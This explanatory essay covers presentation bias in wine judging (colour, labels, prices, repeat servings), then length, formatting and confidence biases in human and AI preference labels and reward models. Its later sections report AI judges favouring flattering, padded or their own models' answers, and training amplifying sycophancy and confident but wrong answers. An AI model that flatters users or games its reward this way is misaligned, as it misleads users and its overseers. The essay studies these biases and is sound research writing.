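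The clear glasses always came second, so practice could explain part of the difference. Experts may be better at telling whether a wine is red or white the second time they smell it, whether or not they can see its colour. Pouring half of the wines into clear glasses first would have controlled for this.

Nguyen and Durner conclude that such descriptors don't help experts assess wine objectively. But when the colour is genuine, using it may make an expert more accurate, as in the blackcurrant example. To find out whether this happens with real experts, researchers would need an independent measure of what each wine smells of, such as a chemical analysis of its aroma compounds.

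Colour seems to matter much less for judgments of quality than for descriptions of smell. In *Colour as a driver of Pinot noir wine quality judgments* (2016), 46 French and New Zealand professionals judged the quality of Pinot noirs in clear and black glasses, and colour was not a major factor. Pinot noir is a good test because the wines are often pale, and people in the trade suspect that judges mark them down for it.

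Parr, Grose and colleagues (2020), in *Perception of quality and complexity in wine*, repeated the comparison with 22 professionals and 18 New Zealand Pinot noirs priced from NZ$13 to NZ$140. The wines averaged 5.97 out of 10 for quality in clear glasses and 5.61 in black ones. The difference did not vary significantly between wines, so hiding the colour lowered scores generally without clearly favouring paler or darker wines.

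Parr and colleagues also conclude, on very little evidence, that colour influences professionals' judgments of the cheapest and most expensive wines. Of the 28 attributes they tested, the effect of the glass differed significantly between wines for only two, familiarity and strength of flavour. With a 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce 1.4 such results on average.

Browner wines got lower quality scores in clear glasses (a correlation of −0.51), but they may also have tasted worse, since the two cheapest wines were the brownest. Comparing colour with the scores from black glasses would help show whether taste contributed, because a correlation there can't come from seeing the wine.

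### Black glasses as a remedy

A black glass hides a wine's colour without changing its smell or taste, which makes it a cleaner remedy than removing names from a grant application. A 1993 experiment by Stillman with flavoured drinks suggests that it also works better than a warning. Parr and colleagues report that colour still significantly influenced Stillman's tasters after they learned that it might not match the flavour.

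Tasters can still guess the colour of a wine in a black glass, just as referees can guess who wrote an anonymous paper. When experts tasted from black glasses in Nguyen and Durner's study, they rated three oak-aged Chardonnays higher for red and dark fruit than the unoaked whites. Nguyen and Durner think the experts smelled oak, assumed the wine was red and rated the fruit accordingly. If they are right, the experts were influenced by a wrong colour instead of the true one. Three wines are not many, but telling judges whether each wine is red or white would easily avoid the risk. The judges would then know what the label would tell them about colour, and the glass would still hide whether the wine is unusually pale or dark.

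Professionals in both Pinot noir studies also gave wines lower ratings in black glasses, perhaps because the unfamiliar glass made them cautious or because they enjoy seeing the wine. If black glasses had the same effect on competition judges, rankings would hardly change, but a competition that gives a medal to every wine above a fixed score would award fewer.

The most serious drawback of a black glass is that it hides real evidence. Colour can indicate a wine's age and sometimes its grape variety, and a clear glass also shows whether the wine is cloudy. In the blackcurrant example, an expert with a black glass is in the same position as the novice. A dye can no longer mislead the expert, but the error rate on ordinary wine rises from 12.5 to 20 percent.

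A competition could keep most of the benefit by having judges score smell and taste from a black glass, hand in those scores, and only then score appearance from a clear one. The organisers could then decide how much appearance should count, instead of leaving each judge to weigh it without noticing. The procedure requires two glasses and more time per wine, and the Pinot noir results suggest it would change few rankings among wines of the same variety.

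## Labels, prices and repeat servings in wine judging

A taster who has seen the bottle knows the wine's name and roughly what it costs, even if a black glass hides its colour. In the best-known test of labels, Frédéric Brochet, then a doctoral student in Bordeaux, gave 57 people the same average red Bordeaux twice, a week apart. They believed one serving was a cheap table wine and the other a *grand cru classé*, one of the region's officially ranked wines.

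Brochet and Morrot report in *Influence of the context on the perception of wine* that these 57 tasters were French students of oenology, the science of winemaking. Fifty-two of them gave the supposed grand cru the higher mark. Popular accounts often call the students experts. Social Media Today's *Wine tasting exposed* quotes a blog that describes them as "57 wine experts" and mistakenly places them in the dyed-wine test, which had 54 tasters.

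Besides the journal article, Brochet describes the test in a prize essay, *Chemical Object Representation in the Field of Consciousness*, and the two accounts agree on the design. The essay shows the marks out of 20 only as a chart, but it gives counts of the tasters' words. They wrote "good" 40 times about the grand cru and 12 times about the table wine. The corresponding counts were 28 and 2 for "woody", and 9 and 27 for "weak".

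Brochet overstates the label's effect in claiming that "a lot" replaced "a little" when the label changed. The students wrote "a little" 62 times about the grand cru and 78 times about the table wine, and "a lot" only six times in total. The label made the descriptions more favourable but did not reverse them.

The essay also implies that everyone tasted the table wine first. If so, anything that made the students more generous in the second week would look like an effect of the label, though it is unlikely to have swayed 52 of the 57. A bigger limitation is that this count doesn't show how large the effect was, since it would be the same if each of the 52 had added a single point. Some students may also have been reluctant to give a famous wine a low mark, whatever they thought of its taste.

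### Prices in a brain scanner

In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008) tested whether price affects more than what people say about a wine. Their 20 tasters were ordinary volunteers, not wine judges. They lay in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen in the brain, sipped what they believed were five different Cabernet Sauvignons and rated how pleasant each was.

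The researchers used only three wines. They presented one as both a $5 and a $45 bottle, another as both a $10 and a $90 bottle, and the third as a $35 bottle. The volunteers thought the study was about how sampling time affects flavour, according to the NEJM summary *or, at least, wines by their price tags*.

Volunteers rated the same wine higher when it had a higher price. Activity also rose in their medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region many researchers think registers how pleasant an experience is. Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception* reports that when the volunteers later tasted the wines without prices, they liked the cheapest one best.

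Two of the researchers drew different conclusions from the scans. Baba Shiv said in a Stanford press release (2008) that price "can actually affect real quality". Antonio Rangel told Caltech that the extra brain activity was the only firm finding, but that it was difficult to believe the volunteers' experience hadn't changed. Rangel's reading is safer because the brain's valuation system, which includes neighbouring parts of the frontal cortex, responds to expected rewards as well as experienced ones. The scans could therefore partly show people looking forward to an expensive wine.

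Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, repeated the experiment with 30 people and found the price effect again. The same wines had an average pleasantness rating of 4.19 when the stated price was €3 and 5.21 when it was €18. In a blind tasting a week later, the average was 5.03, so the researchers concluded that low prices had lowered the ratings more than high prices had raised them.

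This conclusion is less reliable than the gap of about one point between ratings at the two prices, because it depends on blind ratings from a different session. If people enjoyed the wine 0.3 points more in the blind session, for instance because they were not lying in a scanner, the low price would have lowered ratings by only about half a point and the high price would have raised them by about as much.

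### Prices at a public tasting

*Price information influences the subjective experience of wine* (Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues, 2021) moved the experiment to a more natural setting, an open evening at the University of Basel. There, 140 members of the public, aged 16 to 78, tasted three Italian red wines twice, once without a price and once with one, and rated them from 1 to 6. Some saw the cheapest wine at four times its real price, and some saw the most expensive one at a quarter of its real price.

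The table shows the average ratings for pleasantness.

| Wine | No price | Lower price | Higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest (10 francs) | 2.53 | 2.53 (true, 10 francs) | 3.04 (false, 40 francs) |
| Most expensive (65 francs) | 2.36 | 2.36 (false, 16 francs) | 2.60 (true, 65 francs) |

Werner and colleagues conclude that a false high price makes cheap wine more pleasant, while a false low price doesn't make expensive wine less pleasant. Their data give little support for this contrast. The cheap wine's rating rose by 0.51 points and the expensive wine's fell by 0.24, but the 95 percent interval for the expensive wine runs from a loss of about 0.7 to a gain of about 0.3. Chance could easily explain the difference in size between the two changes. On average, the higher price raised ratings by about 0.4 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

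Even this effect is uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.02 for the cheap wine fits a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.05. The researchers also didn't correct for running many tests or ask whether anyone had noticed tasting the same wine twice.

In Basel, wines with a low price scored the same as wines with no price, but in the scanner experiment the unpriced wines scored almost as well as the expensive ones, perhaps because people guess the price when they aren't told it. Visitors who get free wine at a public event may assume it is cheap, so being told it costs 10 francs doesn't change their rating. Volunteers in a wine experiment may expect something better and be disappointed by a price of €3.

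Other studies also disagree about whether high or low prices affect ratings more. Almenberg and Dreber (2011) found that a high price raised ratings, though only among women, while a low price did not reduce them. *Make wine shine* (Masset and Raub, 2022) cites a 2019 study by Goldstein in which calling a wine cheap had the stronger effect. Asking tasters to guess the price of the unlabelled wines would test whether their assumptions about price explain these differences.

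The visitors in Basel also rated how intense each wine tasted. In the blind tasting, these ratings rose steadily with the real price, from 2.73 for the cheapest wine to 3.72 for the most expensive. False prices had no significant effect on them. People could therefore taste a difference between the wines but did not prefer the expensive ones. Labels may influence ratings of specific, noticeable qualities less easily than ratings of how good a wine is.

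### Is the price useful evidence?

Relying on price would be sensible if expensive wines tasted better to people who didn't know what they cost. Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues tested this in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (2008), using 6,175 blind ratings from 17 American tastings. The 506 tasters rated 523 wines as bad, okay, good or great. About 12 percent of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course. Neither the tasters nor the servers knew anything about a wine except its colour.

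Untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. If one wine cost ten times as much as another, the model predicts that untrained tasters would rate the more expensive wine 4 points lower on a 100-point scale, while trained tasters would rate it 7 points higher. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but the trained tasters' preference for expensive wine is not (p = 0.095). Price and training together explained only 0.5% of the variation in ratings.

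The study is better evidence about ordinary wines than about luxury ones. Prices ranged from $1.65 to $150, but after Goldstein and colleagues dropped the cheapest and most expensive tenths, the rest cost $6 to $15. Within that range, trained and untrained tasters disagreed even more.

For most drinkers, then, a wine's price is poor evidence of how much they would enjoy it without knowing the price. They may still enjoy an expensive bottle more because they know what it cost, and a host has no reason to hide that. A competition judge has a different job, because buyers use medals to learn something they can't learn from the price.

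None of these price experiments used competition judges. Evidence on whether expertise protects tasters from the influence of labels is mixed. Masset and Raub cite a 2018 study by Aqueveque in which experts relied less than novices on cues such as price. But *Impact of wine tasters' expectations on wine quality ratings and willingness-to-pay* found that experienced tasters changed their ratings more after receiving manipulative information. Experts' knowledge of labels may mislead them in the same way as their knowledge of colour.

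### Before or after the first sip

A label could change how a wine tastes, or only how people rate it afterwards. Siegrist and Cousin (2009), in *Expectations influence sensory experience in a wine tasting*, separated these possibilities by varying when tasters learned a critic's score. They used an Argentine red that had earned 92 points from Robert Parker's magazine, according to the wine blog Dr. Vino. Some of the 163 volunteers learned the real score, and others heard that it was 72.

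According to Scientific American's *Grape Expectations*, the researchers randomly divided the volunteers into five groups. Two groups heard one of the scores before tasting, two heard one after tasting but before rating the wine, and one heard no score. The low score reduced ratings only when people heard it before tasting, which suggests that it changed the experience itself, as in the pub experiment with vinegar in beer.

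With about 33 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about half a standard deviation among those who heard the verdict late. The timing could also matter even if an early verdict changes only people's opinion of a wine and not how it tastes to them, because someone who has already decided that a wine is good may stick to that opinion when a critic disagrees.

An early label influences a taster's judgment as it forms. Brochet and Morrot's students seem to have tasted differently depending on the label, since most looked for faults in the wine labelled table wine and for qualities in the one labelled grand cru. A student who spent the tasting looking for faults can't correct for this afterwards by adding a few points, because they don't know what they would have noticed otherwise.

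A competition should therefore keep the label hidden until judges have tasted the wine and submitted a score. Revealing the label right after the tasting may be enough on average, but waiting for the score also prevents judges from changing their scores to match a famous name. If the organisers want judges to consider a producer's record, for example to predict how well a wine will age, they can ask for a second score after revealing the label. Comparing the two scores would show how much the label changed each judge's mind.

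Judges need some information before they score a wine. A judge who doesn't know that a wine is meant to be sweet may mark it down for sweetness. The California State Fair gives its judges each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar on the scoring form. The sugar level probably helps them apply the right standard, but a famous vintage could raise their expectations much as a high price does.

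### The same wine three times

Hiding the label doesn't make judges consistent. Robert Hodgson, a winemaker and retired professor, showed this at the California State Fair between 2005 and 2008. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) describes how panels of four judges tasted about 30 wines at a time without knowing that some of the wines were poured three times from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year.

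Only about 10 percent of the judges scored repeat servings of the same wine within one medal category. Another 10 percent sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold. Scores typically varied by about 4 points either way on a scale that in practice runs from 80 to 100, so a wine scored at 90 might get 86 or 94 a few minutes later. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, which suggests that competitions are better at rejecting poor wines than at choosing among good ones.

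A judge who gives the same wine two different medals can't be following a consistent taste. The cause might be tiredness or the wine that came just before. This differs from disagreement between grant reviewers, who may have different ideas of what makes a good project. In a blind tasting that Brochet describes, eight people ranked 18 wines, and their combined rankings did not reliably favour any wine over another, perhaps because they liked different things.

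### More judges or better judges

As in grant review, averaging several scores reduces random error but not a shared bias. Suppose one wine deserves 2 points more than another, and each judge's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The table shows how often the better wine gets the higher average, first in a blind tasting and then when a famous label raises every judge's score for the worse wine by 3 points.

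| Judges | Blind | Famous label on the worse wine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 43% |
| 4 | 76% | 36% |
| 16 | 92% | 24% |

With the labels hidden, more judges make the result more accurate. With the labels visible, they make the wrong result more certain.

A panel of four would still choose the wrong wine about a quarter of the time, and real panels may do worse. Hodgson found that only about half of the State Fair's panels based their awards solely on the wine's quality. If a panel's judges all taste in the same order, a very sweet wine may make the next one seem sour to all of them, and averaging their scores won't remove that error. Giving each judge a different order would help and take little extra work.

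Selecting consistent judges has not worked well. The State Fair once required judges to pass a consistency test but later dropped the requirement. In *Observations on Wine Judging* (2019), Pucilowski looks back on eight to ten years of testing judges for the Fair and tells them, "you are NOT that consistent". Hodgson helped develop a formal test, described in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013). Few judges at a major competition passed it, and many who failed had extensive professional experience, so a competition couldn't rely on experience instead of testing.

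A short test also passes some judges by luck. Suppose a judge ignores the wine and at random gives 20 percent of glasses no award, 40 percent a bronze, 30 percent a silver and 10 percent a gold. The chance of giving the same result to three glasses of one wine is

0.2³ + 0.4³ + 0.3³ + 0.1³ = 10 percent.

Testing this judge with two different wines, each poured three times, would reduce the chance of passing to 1 percent. Hodgson found that judges who were consistent one year were ordinary the next, and luck may explain this. If so, inviting back only the consistent judges would bring little improvement.

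Hidden repeats are still a useful check on the competition as a whole, because they show how large a difference in scores the organisers should ignore. Judges can be told about the check. In a study summarised by UC Davis, the tasters, three quarters of them winemakers, knew that researchers were checking their consistency, but not which wines in the large flights were duplicates. The repeated wine should resemble the wines around it, because judges will easily recognise an unusual one.

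Repeating a wine in exactly the same form can't reveal a presentation effect, however. A judge who gives every dark wine 3 extra points will do so each time and look perfectly consistent. To catch this, the organisers could serve the same wine once in a clear glass and once in a black one, varying which comes first. If 70 judges each have a random error of 4 points, the average difference between the two servings would have a standard error of

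4 × √2 / √70 = 0.7 points.

A competition of the State Fair's size could therefore reliably detect a presentation effect of about 2 points by adding one glass per judge.

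## Length and formatting in human and AI preference labels

A preference labeller reads a prompt and picks the better of two answers shown side by side. This looks simpler than judging wine because it requires no scale or standard for a gold medal. Unlike a wine judge's scores, though, the labels change the model that writes the next answers, so a slight preference for long or heavily formatted answers can grow considerably as the model is trained.

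### From a choice to a trained model

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe the usual procedure, which AI developers call reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score R. They fit it so that the scores reproduce the labellers' choices:

P(A beats B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by 0.4 wins 60 percent of the time. The labels don't record why anyone chose an answer, so if the chosen answers tend to have bullet points, bullet points can raise the score.

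The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty of strength λ keeps the language model close to its starting point. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) follows a labelling bias through these steps on the assumption that the algorithm finds the best possible trade-off between score and penalty. In that case training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

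e^(difference in score / λ).

Suppose labellers pick the version with bullet points 52.5 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.1. With λ at 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, training multiplies the odds of bullet points by about 12. If 10 percent of answers had bullet points before training, 58 percent would have them afterwards.

Real training stops short of this ideal, and nobody has measured how much a labelling bias grows in commercial systems. Even so, the formula implies that the bias must already be in the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which analyses models' habit of agreeing with users, points out that optimisation can enlarge a bias but can't create one.

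### What goes with winning votes

Most of the recent evidence on human labels comes from arenas, public websites where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 115,396 comparisons made in 2024 and 2025 on Arena, the largest such site. They had an AI judge score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10 so that they could compare equally accurate answers.

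An answer one standard deviation longer, on a logarithmic scale, won 60 percent of the time. The spread of lengths suggests that one standard deviation means roughly three times as many words. By comparison, a perfectly accurate answer beat one scored 7 for accuracy 57 percent of the time. Voters cared more about serious errors, since an answer scored 7 beat one scored 3 in 73 percent of cases.

Users disagreed much more about formatting than about length. Only 9 percent preferred shorter answers, but 46 percent disliked emoji and 42 percent preferred an answer without a table. On average, users liked emoji very slightly, about as much as they liked bullet points in the example above. A single model trained on everyone's votes could therefore use emoji in most answers, even though nearly half of users disliked them.

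*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses about 137,000 votes on a French government arena. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose when an answer had one standard deviation more of each feature than its rival. All the estimates adjust for which models wrote the answers, and the last column uses slightly fewer votes.

| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting held constant | With length and language also held constant |
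|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27% | +19% | +11% |
| Headers | +22% | +9% | +7% |
| Lists | +17% | +7% | +2% |
| Emoji | +9% | +4% | +3% |

An 11 percent rise in the odds raises a 50 percent chance of winning to 52.6 percent. The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have headers, lists and bold text, so the estimate for a feature considered alone includes effects of the others. In the final column, varied vocabulary was associated with a 17 percent rise in the odds, more than any kind of formatting, and length with an 8 percent rise.

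These are correlations, and they have the same weakness as comparisons of neat essays with untidy ones. A model that gives fuller explanations may also organise them under headings. Fradkin and colleagues adjust for accuracy, but a longer answer can be more complete without being more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues say their data can't separate a preference for presentation from a preference for the better answers that often come with it.

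Some findings suggest that the effect of length alone is smaller than it looks. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an extra standard deviation of length went with ratings 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for lists and headings. When people compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, the figure for length fell to 1.84 points. Answers from the same model should differ less in quality, so part of the 5.56 points probably came from better models writing longer answers.

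Preferred answers can also be longer but worse. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical questions with separate ratings of their safety. The preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to receive worse ratings on the criteria most important for safety.

Arena voters may rely on form partly because they don't read closely. The French arena's organisers acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026) that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text raised the odds of winning by 16 percent after a single question but by only 3 percent after a longer conversation. People who keep talking to a model may learn more about it and rely less on bold text. They may also differ from other users and ask different questions.

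### Changing only the form

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran an experiment closer to the ones with recopied essays. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length, while changing nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote each result to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Because both versions had been rewritten, the comparison avoids the problem in Wolfe's essay experiment, where only one version contained copyists' errors.

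For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Among pairs with a clear result, the majority preferred the longer version in only 34 percent and the version with more jargon in 21 percent, but they preferred the version with more structure, such as lists, in around 90 percent.

The result for length need not contradict the arena votes, because a long answer in an arena usually contains more information, while these long versions contained the same information in more words. People seem to like the extra information and dislike padding. The raters also had to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them read more carefully than arena voters do.

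The average preference on length is more reliable than the verdict on any one pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement figures imply that all three raters agreed on only about one length pair in six. Three coin tosses all match one time in four, although the raters could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity less likely. With 89 usable pairs, the 95 percent interval for the preference for longer responses runs from about 24 to 44 percent, so these raters are very unlikely to prefer padding in general.

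A confident tone may do more harm than padding, because it can hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models a hidden instruction to answer either assertively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out answers where the model refused to help.

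| Instruction to the model | Answers crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found fewer errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found more. Part of the overall gap between the two groups arose because Hosking and colleagues combined about four crowdworkers' marks by majority, so an error that only one crowdworker noticed didn't count. But they applied the same rule to every tone, so that doesn't explain why the gap widened as the answers became more assertive.

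The researchers' own percentages are less certain because they rest on only 6, 12 and 14 wrong answers. The content also varied, because the models wrote a new answer under each instruction. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. A cleaner experiment would put the same false statement in a confident and a hesitant sentence and count how many people catch the error in each version.

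Hosking and colleagues also found something like a halo effect, where answers that made a bad impression in one respect seem to have lost credit in others. As an attention check, they paired some prompts with answers to different prompts. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

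### AI judges and reward models

Developers increasingly use AI judges as well as people to compare answers. An early experiment, *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), found that formatting could strongly sway AI judges. The researchers took answers with bold text, lists or emoji and removed only that feature. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, preferred the version with bold text 89.5 percent of the time, the version with emoji 87 percent and the version with a list 76 percent. If the formatting adds nothing, an unbiased judge would choose the formatted version about 50 percent of the time.

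In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), twelve AI judges chose the longer answer 64.9 percent of the time on average, modestly more often than people, who chose it 60.2 percent of the time on the same comparisons. The answers differed in content as well as length, so a judge could match people's overall rate and still treat padding differently.

In a rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, four reward models preferred the padded version of an answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for people. They preferred the version with jargon 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for people, so the models were nearly indifferent to jargon while people disliked it. The models and people agreed about lists. Three AI judges also chose the more flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people did so about half the time.

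The labels used to train those reward models help explain the results. In a sample of 2,500 labelled pairs, answers with a list won 65.5 percent of the time against answers without one, and answers with jargon won 54 percent of the time against answers without it. Jargon in ordinary answers often belongs there, because the question is technical. Such labels therefore do little to train a reward model to penalise jargon added for no purpose, which a human reader notices at once.

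Order affects AI judges much more than it affects people. When people voted in the two arenas, each position won almost exactly half the time. In *PRIMEAPE*, the AI judges gave the same verdict in both orders in only 64.8 percent of comparisons. They chose whichever answer came first in both orders 15 percent of the time, and whichever came second 4.2 percent of the time.

A preference for the first answer does limited damage if developers randomise the order. Long and short answers then benefit equally often, so the labels become less reliable but don't train a reward model to favour either. A preference for long answers skews the labels in the same direction every time, so collecting more of them won't remove it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that wordiness was a bigger problem than answer order among judges that read images as well as text.

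The order of answers can distort measurements of other biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested AI judges on pairs where the right verdict was a tie, so that any consistent preference would reveal a bias. But in the formatting test the formatted answer always came first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would appear to favour formatting. Length can interfere in a similar way, so when *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested biases other than length, it kept only pairs in which the losing answer was at most twice as long as the winner.

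### A preference for familiar text

AI judges also tend to favour answers written by themselves or by related models. In *PRIMEAPE*, nine of twelve combinations of judge and answering model showed this preference, which ranged from 5.2 to 11 percentage points. The largest was GPT-5's preference for answers from GPT-4, an older model from the same company.

A judge model might favour answers from related models because it is biased towards them or because those answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes how researchers try to separate the two explanations, for example by using questions with verifiable answers. If a judge picks a related model's wrong answer over another model's right one, quality can't explain the choice.

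Earlier studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* link a language model's preference for its own writing to how predictable it finds the text. A model assigns a probability to every word it reads, and text in its own style gets high probabilities. This resembles processing fluency in people, who may mistake easy reading for good writing. If the explanation is right, hiding the author's name won't be enough to remove the preference, because the familiar style remains.

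*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling AI judges who wrote an answer also biased them, in both directions. Developers can easily leave this information out.

### How far the habits grow

The length imbalance in preference labels is often tiny. In one dataset examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers were on average only 2.87 words longer than the rejected ones. Training can turn such small differences into conspicuous patterns in a model's answers.

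Singhal and colleagues trained a model to answer general questions, using human labels that only slightly favoured longer answers. Its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, the reward had barely improved, and only 2 percent of the total gain came from anything other than length. Their reward model correctly predicted which answer people would choose 61.5 percent of the time, so it had learned little besides length that could guide the training.

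They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. The resulting model beat the original in 56 percent of comparisons by simulated human raters, nearly matching the 58 percent for the normal reward. The raters weren't simply choosing the longer answer, because the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48 percent of the time. Training for length seems to have also changed how the model wrote.

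Zhang and colleagues found that a small amount of biased data can make a reward model prefer lists and bold text much more often. They removed every example containing a list from a set of labels and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists 51 percent of the time, which is almost neutral. After they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, equal to 0.7 percent of the data, the preference rose to 77.5 percent. The same amount of biased data raised the preference for bold text from 57.5 to 88 percent.

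This result is less surprising than the 0.7 percent figure suggests. Because the researchers had removed all the other lists, the added pairs were the reward model's only training data on lists, and the list was preferred in every one. In ordinary data, where lists sometimes lose, the same number of biased pairs would presumably have less effect. The experiment still shows that the overall share of biased labels is a poor measure of the danger when a feature is rare.

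Zhang and colleagues then used several reward models to train a language model that already tended to use lists and bold text. It used both more often after training, even with the reward model trained on the filtered labels. This may be because a model can change its formatting more easily than the quality of its content. The answers with lists may also have been better in other ways, in which case their higher scores were justified.

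The evidence that labellers caused AI models to overuse certain words is weaker. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared a small Llama model before and after training that included human feedback. The trained version used the verb "underscore" 29 times as often. They then showed people pairs of scientific abstracts, similar in length and generated from the same notes, in which one abstract contained more of the words that training had made common. People chose that abstract in 52.4 percent of 4,039 ratings.

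A preference that small could produce a large change in a model, according to the formula at the start of this section, but it isn't clear that the preference exists. The researchers' main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis allows for this, but it tests whether the figure differs from zero rather than from 50 percent, which would mean no preference. The figure's standard error is about 1.6 points, so chance could produce a result of 52.4 percent. People also disliked abstracts containing "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most.

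According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of all answers but contained two thirds of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as common in them as in other answers.

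The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI suggests that its developers reinforced the habit by training later models on text written by earlier ones. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. This reward was designed for a particular style, not based on ordinary users' choices, but a habit of using bold text could spread in the same way. Removing a bias from new labels may not be enough if the old habit survives in the training text.

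### AI as referee and examiner

AI systems that review papers respond to author names much as human referees do. *Prestige over merit* (2025) gave AI reviewers and editors the same manuscripts under randomly assigned author identities that varied in institution, gender and race. Showing the identities reduced recommendations to reject by about a quarter of the average rejection rate. Institutional prestige had the largest effect, and papers attributed to less prestigious institutions received lower quality scores in every field.

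The AI reviewers may have learned from their training text that famous universities produce better papers, since animus or a wish to please colleagues can't explain this result. Prestige would then be fair evidence to someone who hadn't read the paper, but these reviewers had the manuscript. Software can delete names before an AI reviewer sees a paper, which is easier than keeping a human referee from searching online. Language models can sometimes guess the authors from an abstract, though, so deleting names may not hide them completely.

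The experiment in which a language model rewrote 40 percent of each paper suggests that polish also affects AI reviewers. Layout can affect only those that receive images of the pages. Extracted text doesn't show whether the authors used Word or LaTeX, although it may include the symbols that mark headings and bold type.

Bad handwriting can't affect an AI system that grades typed essays, but spelling, length or a student's name still can. Exam boards could check for this cheaply with the methods Russell and Tao used on teachers. They could submit each essay with and without its spelling errors, or under different names, and compare the content scores. If each version is graded in a new session, earlier versions can't influence the score, so an AI grader, unlike a teacher, can score every version of every essay.

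### Labellers and expert panels

Preference labellers often have less time than expert judges, and usually less expertise. Hosking's crowdworkers earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error. Their median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes on each pair, although they were instructed to look facts up online. Those who only gave overall scores took less than a minute and a half. Feld's economists spent four and a half minutes on a single paper, and they already knew the subject.

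Attention is a problem too. Juzek and Ward excluded 158 of their 400 participants for failing attention checks, and others for answering too fast to have read the text. Professional labelling companies may select and supervise people better, but their methods are mostly secret. More expertise would probably help labellers notice errors, but it might not make presentation influence them less, given how strongly colour seems to affect experienced wine tasters.

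Asking labellers to choose between two answers, rather than score each one, has the advantage that it doesn't matter how harsh or lenient they are. But presentation can decide the result when the answers are about equally good. Suppose good formatting adds 0.4 to an answer's log-odds of winning. This raises its chance from 50 to 60 percent against an equally good plain answer, but only from 10 to 14 percent against a much better one.

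Developers often create close comparisons of this kind. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had one model write five answers to each prompt, then trained it on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. Answers from the same model tend to be similar in quality, so form is more likely to determine which one wins. Grant panels face a similar problem with proposals near the funding line, though those proposals usually come from different applicants.

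The most important difference is that training adapts the model to the rater's preferences. A student who learns that a teacher likes neat pages can write the next essay more neatly, but has few chances to learn what else the teacher likes. A language model can write many thousands of answers during training and receive a score for each. If padding or a confident tone raises the score even slightly, training is likely to make the model use it more.

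Once training has made every answer long, length no longer distinguishes a thorough answer from an empty one. Employers adjusted when tailored cover letters similarly stopped being useful evidence, but a reward model trained on old labels keeps rewarding length until someone retrains it.

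## Corrections tested in preference labelling

The cheapest correction leaves the labels alone and adjusts the statistics afterwards. Arenas and benchmarks rank AI models by fitting a formula to many comparisons, and that formula can include a term for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability. The style difference could be how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the weight on length that best fits the votes. Setting the style difference to zero gives an estimate of which would win if both answers were equally long.

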